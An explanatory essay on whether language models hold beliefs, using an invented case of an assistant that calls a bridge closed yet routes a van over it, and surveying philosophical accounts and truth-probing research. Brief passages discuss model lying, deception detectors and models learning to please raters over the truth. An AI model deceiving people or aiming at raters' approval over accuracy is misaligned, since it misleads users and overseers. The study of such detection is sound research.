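# Belief attribution and rational criticism of AI systems whose internal states conflict

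## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and companies also use these models as agents, passing their text to other software as instructions to book, send or steer something. Such a system can give one answer about a fact and then act as though the opposite were true. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to describe this. Some doubt that the system has beliefs at all, and those who think it does have not settled which beliefs to attribute to it or whether it is irrational in the way a person would be.

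In an invented case, a courier firm uses an assistant built on a language model. The assistant receives a notice that the bridge over the river is closed for repairs. A dispatcher asks whether the bridge is open, and the assistant answers that it is closed. The dispatcher then asks for a delivery route to an address on the far bank, and the assistant gives one that crosses the bridge.

Does the assistant believe anything about the bridge, or does it only produce sentences about it? If it does believe something, it might believe that the bridge is closed (judging by its answer), that the bridge is open (judging by its route), both, or something less definite. The contradiction might be irrational, or it might be a plain defect, like a sticking key on a keyboard. Which it is depends partly on whether the assistant has beliefs. If it has none, it has no contradictory ones, and there is little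 basis for calling it irrational.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. At each step the model received the whole map and picked one of four directions. The researchers looked closely at three steps on which it walked into a wall. When they asked about the same map, the model correctly reported each time that the direction it had picked was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the correct reports may rest on information that played no part in the original choice.

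*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to the van example. It placed agents in a simulated Hong Kong and, once an agent had set out, told it that a stretch of its route was closed. The closure stayed marked on a map that the agent could open. Across twelve models, agents respected the closure in only 10% to 46.7% of runs. The other runs are weak evidence that the agents believed the road was open, because the same agents almost never completed a long route even with every road open. Some of them may have had no working plan for the closure to change.

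### How a language model works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). After "The bridge is", the token "closed" might get a probability of 0.9 and "open" most of the rest. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that to produce a text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence. The program often picks at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

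The computation runs through a neural network, a stack of layers made of simple connected units. The program first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then recalculates every list, mixing in some information from other tokens in the sequence, so the numbers for "it" can come to reflect that "it" refers to the bridge. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights, the strengths of the connections between units, determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Researchers looking for something like a belief inside a model mostly study the activations.

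Training sets the weights in two stages. In the first, pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting pre-trained model continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. The courier firm's assistant would be a fine-tuned model. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that the difference between pre-trained and fine-tuned models bears on whether a model can have beliefs.

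Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a program trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. The argument leaves out fine-tuning and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. They are also wary of the opposite mistake, crediting a model with too much because it passes a test. A model can pass by picking up on surface regularities and then fail when someone rewords the questions.

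While the assistant is in use, it works from its weights and the text in its context window. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how such systems acquire abilities, the window holds the operator's standing instructions, any worked examples and the record of the tools the model has used, and information that no longer fits is lost. The weights normally stay fixed during use, though a method called test-time training updates some of them. When the weights are fixed, an agent that resolves a difficult request today starts from scratch if the request comes back tomorrow, unless other software keeps notes and supplies them again, as The Memory Company's *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains.

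If both of the dispatcher's requests arrive in one conversation, the assistant computes the route from text that includes its own earlier answer, "closed". If the courier firm's software opens a fresh context for each request, the two runs share the weights and whatever the software copied into both, and the morning's notice may have reached only one of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, distinguish a model, which is a particular set of weights, from an instance, which is the model together with a particular text in its context window. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A question about what the assistant believes may therefore need to specify which instance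 it is about.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps with problems that take many steps, because the model can build on what it has already written. But the written steps are a doubtful guide to how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. If the assistant wrote "the bridge is closed, so the van must go round" and then sent the van across anyway, the written line would be further, but not conclusive, evidence about what it believes.

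### Belief, credence and internal representation

A belief is a state that represents something as being so and guides what its holder says, infers and does. A human dispatcher who believes that the bridge is closed will say so when asked, infer that deliveries to the far bank will run late, and send the van another way. The assistant says that the bridge is closed but doesn't send the van another way. Theories of belief differ on how much of this pattern a believer has to show, and on whether some identifiable internal state has to produce it.

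Something can carry information without believing anything. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something, but that the system also uses and that can be wrong.

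The last condition is harder to meet than it looks. Millière and Buckner discuss an example in which flies, and occasionally a bee, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. To say that the frog mistook a bee for a fly, we have to say what the state is supposed to detect. According to many theories, this depends on the history that selected the state, which is evolution for a frog and training for a network.

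Even a full representation need not be a belief. Someone who imagines that the bridge is open, or writes a story in which it is, represents it as open without believing that it is. This makes it harder to attribute beliefs to a program that can write stories as readily as it answers questions.

Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the bridge is closed believes very strongly that it is closed. This is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is closed, which is a belief about a probability rather than about the bridge itself. A credence is also different from the probabilities that a language model computes for the next token in a text. A model might give "closed" a high probability after "The bridge is" merely because such sentences often end that way. Researchers disagree about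 whether credences can be inferred from next-token probabilities.

Two states of one system conflict when their contents cannot both be true, or when they guide its behaviour as if that were so. The assistant's answer and its route suggest such a conflict, but we can directly observe only the conflict in behaviour and must infer the states behind it.

### Rational, irrational and arational

People sometimes call a system rational when they mean only that it does its job. In that sense the assistant has failed, and there is little more to ask. Hofweber and colleagues call this the deflationary sense and set it aside. In the sense they use instead, rationality depends on whether a system's beliefs fit together and whether its behaviour comes from them in the right way. The puzzle about the bridge arises in this second sense.

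A toaster is arational, meaning that norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot violate them. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because these norms do apply and the person violates a coherence norm, which is a requirement on how attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. Any one of these beliefs might be reasonable, but holding all three is incoherent.

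Suppose the firm had used an old satellite navigation unit instead of the assistant. The unit's traffic screen lists the bridge as closed, but its route planner uses a map file that nobody has updated, so it directs the van over the bridge. Most people would call the unit faulty, not irrational. If a human dispatcher did the same, people would object, "But you just told me it was closed!" This objection is a rational criticism, and to be rationally criticisable is to be open to such criticism rather than merely wrong, defective or badly made. Philosophers disagree about what that requires. The assistant talks like the dispatcher, but its behaviour doesn't rule out that it is built more like the navigation unit.

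A further distinction affects how far a believer's beliefs can contradict each other. In *Delusions and Madmen*, Smithies, Lennon and Samuels separate the claim that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally from the claim that anyone who has beliefs must in fact hold them rationally, at least to some extent. They accept the first and oppose the second. If only the first is true, the assistant could have wildly contradictory beliefs and be wildly irrational. If the second is also true, enough contradiction would show that the assistant had no beliefs, and therefore that it was not irrational.

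### Why the answer matters

If the assistant has beliefs and mostly acts on them, a manager can predict what it will do in a new situation by working out what it believes and what it is trying to do, much as one would with a colleague. If it works in some quite different way, this method may fail without warning. Smolin and Wilder tested how well the method works. They collected 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. From one group of answers they inferred a single number, which they read as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the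 time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept these results and still deny that the number measures a belief. A single number would also be of little use to the courier firm, because a value that correctly predicted the assistant's answer would wrongly predict its route.

Judgements of honesty depend on belief even more directly. To assert something is to vouch for one's own belief in it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain Moore's paradox, that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it may well be true. If the assistant believed its statement that the bridge was closed, the statement was honest and the route was a failure to act on that belief. If it believed that the bridge was open, the statement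 was a lie despite being true, at least by Hofweber and colleagues' definition of lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes. If the assistant believed nothing, the statement was accurate but neither honest nor dishonest.

Researchers could avoid the issue by recording only whether a model's statements are false, regardless of what it believes, an option that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers. The assistant's answer passes that test. According to the same paper, researchers might want to avoid the issue because context changes what a model seems to believe far more easily than it does for people or animals, and merely describing a situation to a model can lead it to role-play.

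The van is now standing at a barrier, and the right repair depends on what went wrong. Okcu and colleagues note that the same bad move can come from a wrong picture of the surroundings, a preference for the wrong outcome, or a failure to act on correct information, and that each calls for a different repair. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. An agent that asks a patient no follow-up questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating the questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer who knows which can choose the remedy. Blame is a separate matter. A faulty tool reflects on whoever made it, bought it or failed to check it, whereas a charge of irrationality criticises the thinker, so it can be brought against the assistant only if the assistant is a thinker.

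## What makes an internal state a belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief requires. Some would accept a long enough record of the assistant's behaviour as sufficient evidence of whether it has a belief. Others would want to know how it works internally, or whether it is conscious.

### Interpretationism

Interpretationists think that an observer who followed the assistant for a month could find out everything there is to know about what it believes without knowing how it works. The observer would only need to see the notices that come in and the answers and routes that go out. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, put the view roughly like this: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. People meet this condition, but apples don't.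 As they point out, nothing in particular inside the system has to correspond to each belief, and the system need not be intelligent or conscious.

The best-known interpretationists are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson considered someone interpreting a wholly unfamiliar language. The interpreter can guess that a foreign dispatcher's word means "closed" only by assuming that the dispatcher, saying it at the barrier, believes that the bridge is closed. So the interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Dennett also requires that treating the system this way explain it better than treating it as a physical object or a device would. This rules out a thermometer,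 because describing it as believing that the room is cold and wanting to report it explains it no better.

An interpreter has to attribute desires along with beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that for interpretationists, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. If the assistant wants the parcel delivered, its route makes sense only if it believes that the bridge is open. If it wants the van stuck at a barrier, the same route fits a belief that the bridge is closed. An interpreter can't tell which is right from one route, but probably could from a month of routes, since an assistant that wanted vans stuck would send them to other barriers too.

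Some behaviour of language models seems easiest to explain by attributing mental states to them. For example, models can coin names for things they have just made, such as part of a picture drawn in text characters. Lederman and Mahowald argue that saying the model intends to refer to the thing explains this more simply than describing its computation in detail. For an interpretationist, that is direct evidence that the model has intentions, and beliefs to go with them.

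Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that any workable form of interpretationism implies that language agents have beliefs and desires. These agents are language models wrapped in software that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with such agents. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into the plan. Little connects these conversations except the goal of holding a party.

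Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure. They agree that it is natural to say a coding agent has beliefs about the code when it splits up a task, runs tests and changes its plan after a test fails. But such an agent takes its goals from the user's prompt, and its tendencies come from several sources, including training and the operator's instructions, that may not give it one consistent set of aims. They worry most that a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs that explains all of its behavior.

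They suggest two replies. The first is that each session might be a separate agent, so the one playing chess has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. This would resolve the bridge puzzle if the firm's software had opened a new context for each request, but not if both requests came in one conversation. The second is that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe. This is harder to apply to the assistant, which had nothing obvious to gain from giving either a false answer or a useless route.

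### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies. In Ruth Barcan Marcus's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, someone believes a thing if, given their desires and circumstances, they tend to act as though it were so. This view is close to interpretationism but emphasizes the tendencies themselves rather than anyone's interpretation of them. A machine can meet its conditions as easily as it can meet those of interpretationism.

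Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a more demanding version. He compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act and react as extraverts do, whatever brain mechanism produces this. Likewise, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing a friend in a pair, and think less of the friend's taste. An alien with all of these tendencies but a completely different brain would have the belief too. But these tendencies include having feelings and other conscious experiences, so a system with no experiences could at best be an in-between case of believing.

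Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini resist including conscious experience in the account of belief. They argue that if intelligent aliens landed, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel includes experience because we care about what our friends privately think and feel, as well as what they will do. A courier firm may find this reason less compelling, because it mostly wants to know where its vans will go.

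Schwitzgebel has a concept for such purposes. A system has a belief*, with an asterisk, if it has the right tendencies in its behaviour, and in internal states that we can define through behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. For a language model he gives five conditions. A model believes* that the bridge is closed if it would:

- consistently say so when asked directly;
- often say so, or something that fits it, when the closure bears on whatever else it is writing;
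- rarely deny it, deny what obviously follows from it, or profess ignorance;
- commonly draw the obvious conclusions from it, together with its other beliefs*, when they matter to what it writes next;
- stay this way unless it receives evidence that the bridge has opened.

Writing in March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he thought that models did well enough on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, to count as believing* it. He also expected this to change fast, and newer models have long since replaced the ones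 he tested.

The conditions are vague, and Schwitzgebel thinks they should be. Whether to attribute a belief* depends on whether the attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand. He expects people to say naturally that a delivery robot does or doesn't know* that a pavement is closed for construction. The assistant meets the condition about direct questions, at least on the one occasion we know of, but fails the one about drawing conclusions. Someone who only wants to ask it about closures could reasonably say that it believes* the bridge is closed, but that description would be less useful to the van driver.

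### Representationalism

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that the assistant believes the bridge is closed only if it has an internal state that represents the bridge as closed and has the causal role of a belief. Two systems could therefore behave alike even though only one of them had the belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein survey the requirements philosophers have set for a representation, and argue that language models meet each one at least to some degree. Two of these requirements, that the state carries information and that the system uses it, are already part of the definition of an internal representation. Activations that occur mainly when the input reports a closure would carry information about the closure, but the model might never use them. In a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, researchers both read the state of the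 board from the activations and changed the model's next move by editing them.

Another requirement, from Fodor, is that representations interact roughly as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence on this is mixed. Some models that learn a fact as "A is B" fail when a task requires it as "B is A". The Othello model may work out its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results to suggest that a model's representations can be real but very complicated and dependent on context.

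According to structural theories, a set of representations must mirror the relations between the things it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3 for this kind of structure with grids of zeros that contained a single 1. Given sample answers only for northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could also name southerly and westerly ones. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual words no longer matched the usual directions. This suggests it had learned how the directions relate to each other. Structure alone doesn't determine what a state represents, though, because different sets of things can have the same structure.

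The remaining requirement comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents what it was selected to track. On these theories, a frog that mistakes a bee for a fly is representing a fly, because its internal state was selected to track flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training selects much as evolution does, by keeping the weights that reduce errors. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since evolution and training both establish a difference between working properly and going wrong.

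All this supports the claim that language models represent things. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether the representations are beliefs, because a belief must also help to produce action in the right way. It is doubtful that an unstable state, which guides the model under one wording but not another, plays this role. Millière and Buckner report a stricter proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein, who require that a belief-like state be accurate, cohere with other such states, work in the same way across topics and guide what the model produces.

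Still, Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect every activation in a model but not in a person. Researchers could check whether a state representing the closure is present while the assistant computes its route, and whether strengthening that state changes the route. For a language agent, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best candidate for a belief is a sentence in its stored memory rather than an activation. The courier firm's software might store the line "The bridge is closed". Whether this line is a belief would depend on how the rest of the system uses it. If the software never retrieved the line when planning routes, it would play only part of the role of a belief.

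### Truth as the aim of belief

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between kinds of language model. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world and ask whether any of these states is a belief rather than something more like imagining.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that part of what makes a state a belief is that truth is its standard of correctness. If someone falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant, the belief is defective even if it gives them useful confidence in the kitchen, whereas merely imagining it would be no mistake. Whether a model has beliefs therefore depends on what standard applies to its internal states, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that this depends on what the model is for. A purely pre-trained model has only the task of predicting text, so its states are defective if they hinder prediction. Whether they do so doesn't depend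 directly on whether they are true, so truth is not their standard and none of them is a belief.

A model may well predict text better if it represents the world that the text describes. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, but they point out that a simpler, inaccurate picture might sometimes work even better. Suppose that nearly all the training text about the bridge dates from before the repairs. A state that represents the bridge as open would then help the model predict that text, and nothing would be wrong with it as a tool for prediction. Predicting a story can also require a model to represent a false picture. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in which a pre-trained model continues a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent Linda's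 mistaken picture of her colleague.

Fine-tuning can change the standard, because the people who rate a model's answers may reward truthfulness as well as helpfulness or brevity. Training then selects internal states partly for their contribution to true answers, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth can thus become part of the states' function. They describe two other ways this could happen. A model connected to a camera could have states that respond to what is in front of it, much as ours respond to what we see. Or developers could pre-train a model on text chosen because it is true. Text that only happened to be true would not be enough, because a function depends on what something is meant to do, not on what it does by luck.

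Raters, however, reward what they believe to be true. If they all wrongly thought that the bridge was open, they would mark down the answer "closed", and training would push the model towards their mistake. Hofweber and colleagues raise this problem without settling it. They add that a camera shows only how things look, and that philosophers have long had the same worry about human eyes. This comparison helps their case, because if an unreliable link to the truth ruled out belief, people would have no beliefs either. But a model might learn to aim at its raters' approval instead of the truth, and eyes give no approval to aim at. The two aims would lead to different answers where a model had good evidence that its raters were mistaken, so its behaviour in such cases would be evidence of which aim it had.

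According to Millière and Buckner, Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it can select those states for helping to produce factually accurate answers. They also conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If they are right, the route through perception requires more than a camera, because a model trained only to predict the captions of photographs could use the images and still have no task except matching text.

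A different objection is that a training goal does not determine how a system reaches it. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model learning to predict a physics textbook would predict it better by learning some physics, so training on prediction can select for states that track the world. Hofweber and colleagues would reply that truth is then only a means to prediction. But a frog's fly detector is also only a means to survival and reproduction, which are what natural selection rewards, and we still say that its function is to detect prey. If a state's function is what it in particular contributes to success, some states of a pre-trained model could have the function of being accurate, though others, like the outdated picture of the bridge, would not.

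This objection weakens the conclusion that no pre-trained model has beliefs, but pre-training still does not guarantee that any given state has truth as its standard. The objection also applies to fine-tuning, because a model can earn good ratings for truthfulness by learning which answers sound right to raters. The assistant is a fine-tuned model, so Hofweber and colleagues would allow that it might have beliefs, but we cannot tell from its fine-tuning alone which of its states, if any, are beliefs.

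### The case against any attribution

Some critics think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs to language models at all, and that people do it because fluent text reminds them of other people. A milder position, which Millière and Buckner call fictionalist, treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful pretence. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us use words like "belief" without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. On this description, the assistant plays a helpful dispatcher who believes the bridge is closed, and stops playing that character when it plans the route. This is a fair summary of what happened, but it doesn't explain what kind of internal state kept the assistant in character until then.

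*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues more directly that words have a literal meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If so, the assistant's "closed" did not literally mean anything about the bridge. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that meaning and belief are separate questions. Someone who reads French aloud without knowing any may not mean anything by it, but still has beliefs. The claim that models lack intentions is also a claim about their minds, so it needs support from an account of what it takes to have intentions.

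Another worry is that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. Bender and Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander writes about a newly invented catapult, the octopus supposedly has no idea what that is. Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what the octopus could represent, but they note that it might form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also argue that contact can be indirect, since cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. The assistant is connected to the bridge through a notice, as is a human dispatcher who has never been to the river.

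*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two broader strategies for denying that language models have minds, one of which starts from their failures. When a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we suspect memorisation. Models that fail on reworded questions raise the same suspicion. But a failure counts against an ability only if there is no better explanation for it. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. One bad route is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has no beliefs, although if it habitually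 ignored closures, that would be stronger evidence that it has no beliefs about closures.

The other strategy appeals to how models work. On this view, the assistant said "closed" because that was a likely next token, so we don't need a belief to explain it. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the two explanations may both be true, just as explaining someone's behavior by their neurons need not compete with explaining it by their thoughts. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a task in arithmetic as well as prediction. And "it predicts the next token" fits anything the assistant might have said, including "open", so it doesn't help us work out what the assistant will say next. They concede that the strategy works better against reports of conscious experience, because the training text is full of such reports, which may be enough to explain why models produce them.

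Their own position, modest inflationism, is that we can cautiously attribute undemanding mental states to language models while withholding demanding ones such as consciousness. They count belief as undemanding because a model could satisfy some plausible accounts of it, such as Fodor's. Fodor's account might be wrong about human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion. Even then, they argue, a model that satisfied it would have a real, though less demanding, mental state. This answers the charge that talk of a model's beliefs must be a pretence, but it does not establish that any particular model satisfies the account. Goldstein and Levinstein's doubts about action also apply here.

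Millière and Buckner report that Cappelen and Dever take a much bolder view. They argue that because we ordinarily say chatbots answer questions, and nobody can answer a question without having beliefs and intentions, we are justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to chatbots too. By that reasoning, the assistant's answer is evidence that it believes the bridge is closed. But planning a route is as ordinary an act as answering a question, and the assistant's planning seems to presuppose a belief that the bridge is open. To settle what the assistant believes, we would need evidence about the states behind the two acts, and the accounts differ on what that evidence would be.

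| Account | What it takes to believe that the bridge is closed | What to examine when the answer and the route conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The belief is part of the best explanation of the system's behaviour as roughly rational | The whole record of answers and routes, and which beliefs and goals together make most sense of it |
| Dispositionalism about behaviour, including belief* | The system tends to speak, infer and act as if the bridge were closed | What it would do with other questions and requests, and where the pattern breaks down |
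| Dispositionalism that includes experience | The system has these tendencies and also the experiences that go with them, such as surprise at seeing a van cross | The same tendencies, and whether the system is conscious at all |
| Representationalism | An internal state represents the bridge as closed and has the causal role of a belief | Which states are active during the answer and during the route, and whether changing them changes either one |
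| Truth as the standard of belief | A state represents the bridge as closed and is defective if the bridge is open | Whether training selected each state for accuracy, for matching text or for pleasing raters |

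## How belief-like states are looked for inside language models

Researchers most often use a probe to check whether the information that the bridge was closed was present inside the model while it planned the route, because a month of answers and routes would not show this. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations.

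### How a probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers label a long list of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", as true or false. They feed each statement to the language model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, where the model can gather information from the whole sentence. For a small model, this gives a few thousand numbers per statement. They train the probe to predict the labels from these numbers alone, then test it on statements they held back.

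Most truth probes are linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use one of this form:

p = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the list of activations minus their average over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights the probe learned. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A result of 0.97 means that the activations look much more like those for true statements than those for false ones. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a credence of 0.97, because the number also depends on which statements the researchers chose. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction because true statements tend to lie further along it than false ones.

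Since the probe is itself trained, it might learn to tell true statements from false ones even if the model has not. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this with statements about animals. Their probes separated true from false perfectly using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

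*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a different check, using DeepSeek-R1 and a set of exam questions. A probe that could combine activations from many tokens was right 88% of the time, but only 28% of the time when trained on random labels. A linear probe trained on the correct labels was right only 32% of the time. So when a linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form the probe can't detect.

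### Accuracy and the trouble with "not"

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry some information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether the state a probe finds is like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and they think the label "belief-like" is more useful the better the state meets the criteria.

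Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because they think beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true beliefs help explain why it performs so well. They compare this to Davidson's interpreter, who must assume that a speaker knows whether it is raining but need not assume that the speaker is right about monetary policy.

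Researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on statements whose truth they already know, such as where cities are located, and not on statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". Among settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would score just as well.

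In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that classified simple factual sentences as true or false with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. This showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

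Later work suggests two reasons for the failure. One is that probes can be applied too early in the computation. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of a version of Llama-3.1-8B, using only sentences without "not". At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified sentences of this kind almost perfectly but got nearly every negated sentence wrong. For example, they classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. We would expect this if the probes detected whether the two places belong together but missed the "not". From the middle layers on, probes trained in the same way classified negated sentences well.

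The other reason is that some models may have no consistent truth direction to find. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with the older Llama-2-7B, passed on four with Llama-3.1-8B and passed on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe only had to score above chance to pass, but the pattern suggests that the failures came partly from the models.

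*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a later method, from Bürger and colleagues, distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy using one layer of Llama-3-8B. The paper concludes that a model may give a wrong answer even when it has internally worked out the right one. By the same reasoning, the assistant's bad route doesn't show that the assistant had lost track of the closure.

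### Coherence

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If a probe gives 0.9 for "The bridge is closed", it should give about 0.1 for "The bridge is not closed". It should not give a higher number for "The bridge is closed and it is raining" than for "The bridge is closed". Sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same reading. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a probe that works on individual sentences should also work on combinations of them. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements did better than guessing on pairs joined by "and" or "or", though on half of the topics they did noticeably worse with "or".

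Researchers can test a probe for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probe's readings for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without labels, by looking for a property on which a statement and its negation take opposite values. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, which they explain by arguing that too many properties are coherent. The sentences that are true in a consistent novel fit together as well as those true in reality, so a probe could pass every coherence test by detecting whether a sentence is true in the novel.

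### Uniformity

Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's internal states to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a language model to interview job applicants and wants to know what the model really thinks of them. Nobody can label those opinions true or false in advance, so the company would need a probe tested on capital cities and numbers to work on applicants too. They call this a pragmatic requirement. If a model kept track of truth differently for each subject, it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

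The evidence is mixed on whether models represent different types of truth in the same way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one type often did poorly on another, but probes trained on all five together did well. The proposed explanation is that models have several truth directions, some general and others specific to one type.

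Poulis and colleagues found that the wording around a statement also matters. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Probes also did badly when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, close to guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the model represented something about these answers, but not in the same way. The models in this experiment were small, and larger ones may do better.

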